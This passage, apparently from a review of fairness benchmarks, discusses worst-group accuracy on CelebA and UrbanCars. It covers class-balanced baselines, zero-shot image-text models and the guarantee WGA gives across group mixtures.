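Like POTER, the method in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) has class balancing built in. It estimates how uncertain a network is about each example, then adjusts the classifier on class-balanced samples, using the uncertainty to weight the examples that the network got wrong. The most informative baseline for a method like this keeps the class-balanced samples and gives every example the same weight.

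### Models that never trained on the skewed data

WGA means something different for a model that has never trained on the benchmark. The 194 image-text models that Sarridis and colleagues tested, for example, could not gain from correcting CelebA's class proportions. They classify an image by choosing the class whose short description matches it best.

The wording of the descriptions now helps set the threshold. Sarridis and colleagues described blond people with phrases such as "a photo of a person with golden hair", and everyone else with six other hair colors plus "brunette" and "bald". Adding or rewording a description can make "blond" the better match for more faces, both women's and men's. They repeated the tests with 80 standard sentence templates and found similar trends across models. For example, the rank correlation between model size and CelebA score was 0.48 with the first set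 of descriptions and 0.49 with the second. These correlations summarize 194 models, so an individual model's score could still change with the wording.

These models may also have learned from captioned web photographs to associate blond hair with women, so a low WGA can still reflect reliance on gender. For CelebA, the paper reports only WGA, not precision or the accuracy for each group. A score of 86% could therefore come from a model that largely ignores gender or from one whose descriptions happen to set a favorable threshold.

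Even very weak models can get a middling WGA. The models trained on the smallest data source, with 13 million image-text pairs, classified only 3.8% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. Their WGA on CelebA averaged 44.4%, which is higher than the 40.3% that Garg and colleagues list for an ERM network trained on 162,770 CelebA faces, though both are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

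High CelebA scores are also weak evidence of how a model handles other misleading attributes. Sarridis and colleagues ran the same models on UrbanCars, where each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or rural background next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. Both the background and the object can mislead a model about the type of car. One SigLIP model scored 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars, while a model from the next generation, SigLIP2, scored 87.3% and 48.8%.

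For UrbanCars, they also broke the results down by how many of the two cues conflicted with the car. The rank correlation between model size and performance was 0.52 when both cues matched the car and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlation with the amount of training data barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. A shifted threshold is unlikely to explain this contrast, because both categories contain urban and country cars, and a shift that helps one type hurts the other. This breakdown is more informative about misleading cues than the WGA of either benchmark.

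### Reasons to keep the benchmarks

Class imbalance and misleading attributes often occur together in real data. In the skin photographs, for example, few of the spots are cancers, and 43% of the harmless ones have a colored patch beside them. A hospital would want a classifier that copes with both problems, and would have little reason to care which one a training method mainly solved. Removing class imbalance from every benchmark would make the results easier to interpret, but the benchmarks would be less like the conditions in which people use such classifiers.

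*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* points out that a classifier's accuracy on any mixture of the groups is at least as high as its WGA. Average accuracy provides no such guarantee. A model with a true WGA of 85% on CelebA's groups would be right at least 85% of the time on any mix of blond and non-blond women and men, whether it reached that WGA by ignoring gender or by moving its threshold. The guarantee assumes that the photographs within each group stay similar, which a new camera or a new country could change.

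The guarantee justifies using WGA to choose a classifier when the future mix of groups is unknown, but not using WGA alone to explain why one training method beats another. Researchers can use existing datasets for both purposes if they publish every group's accuracy and add a class-balanced baseline.
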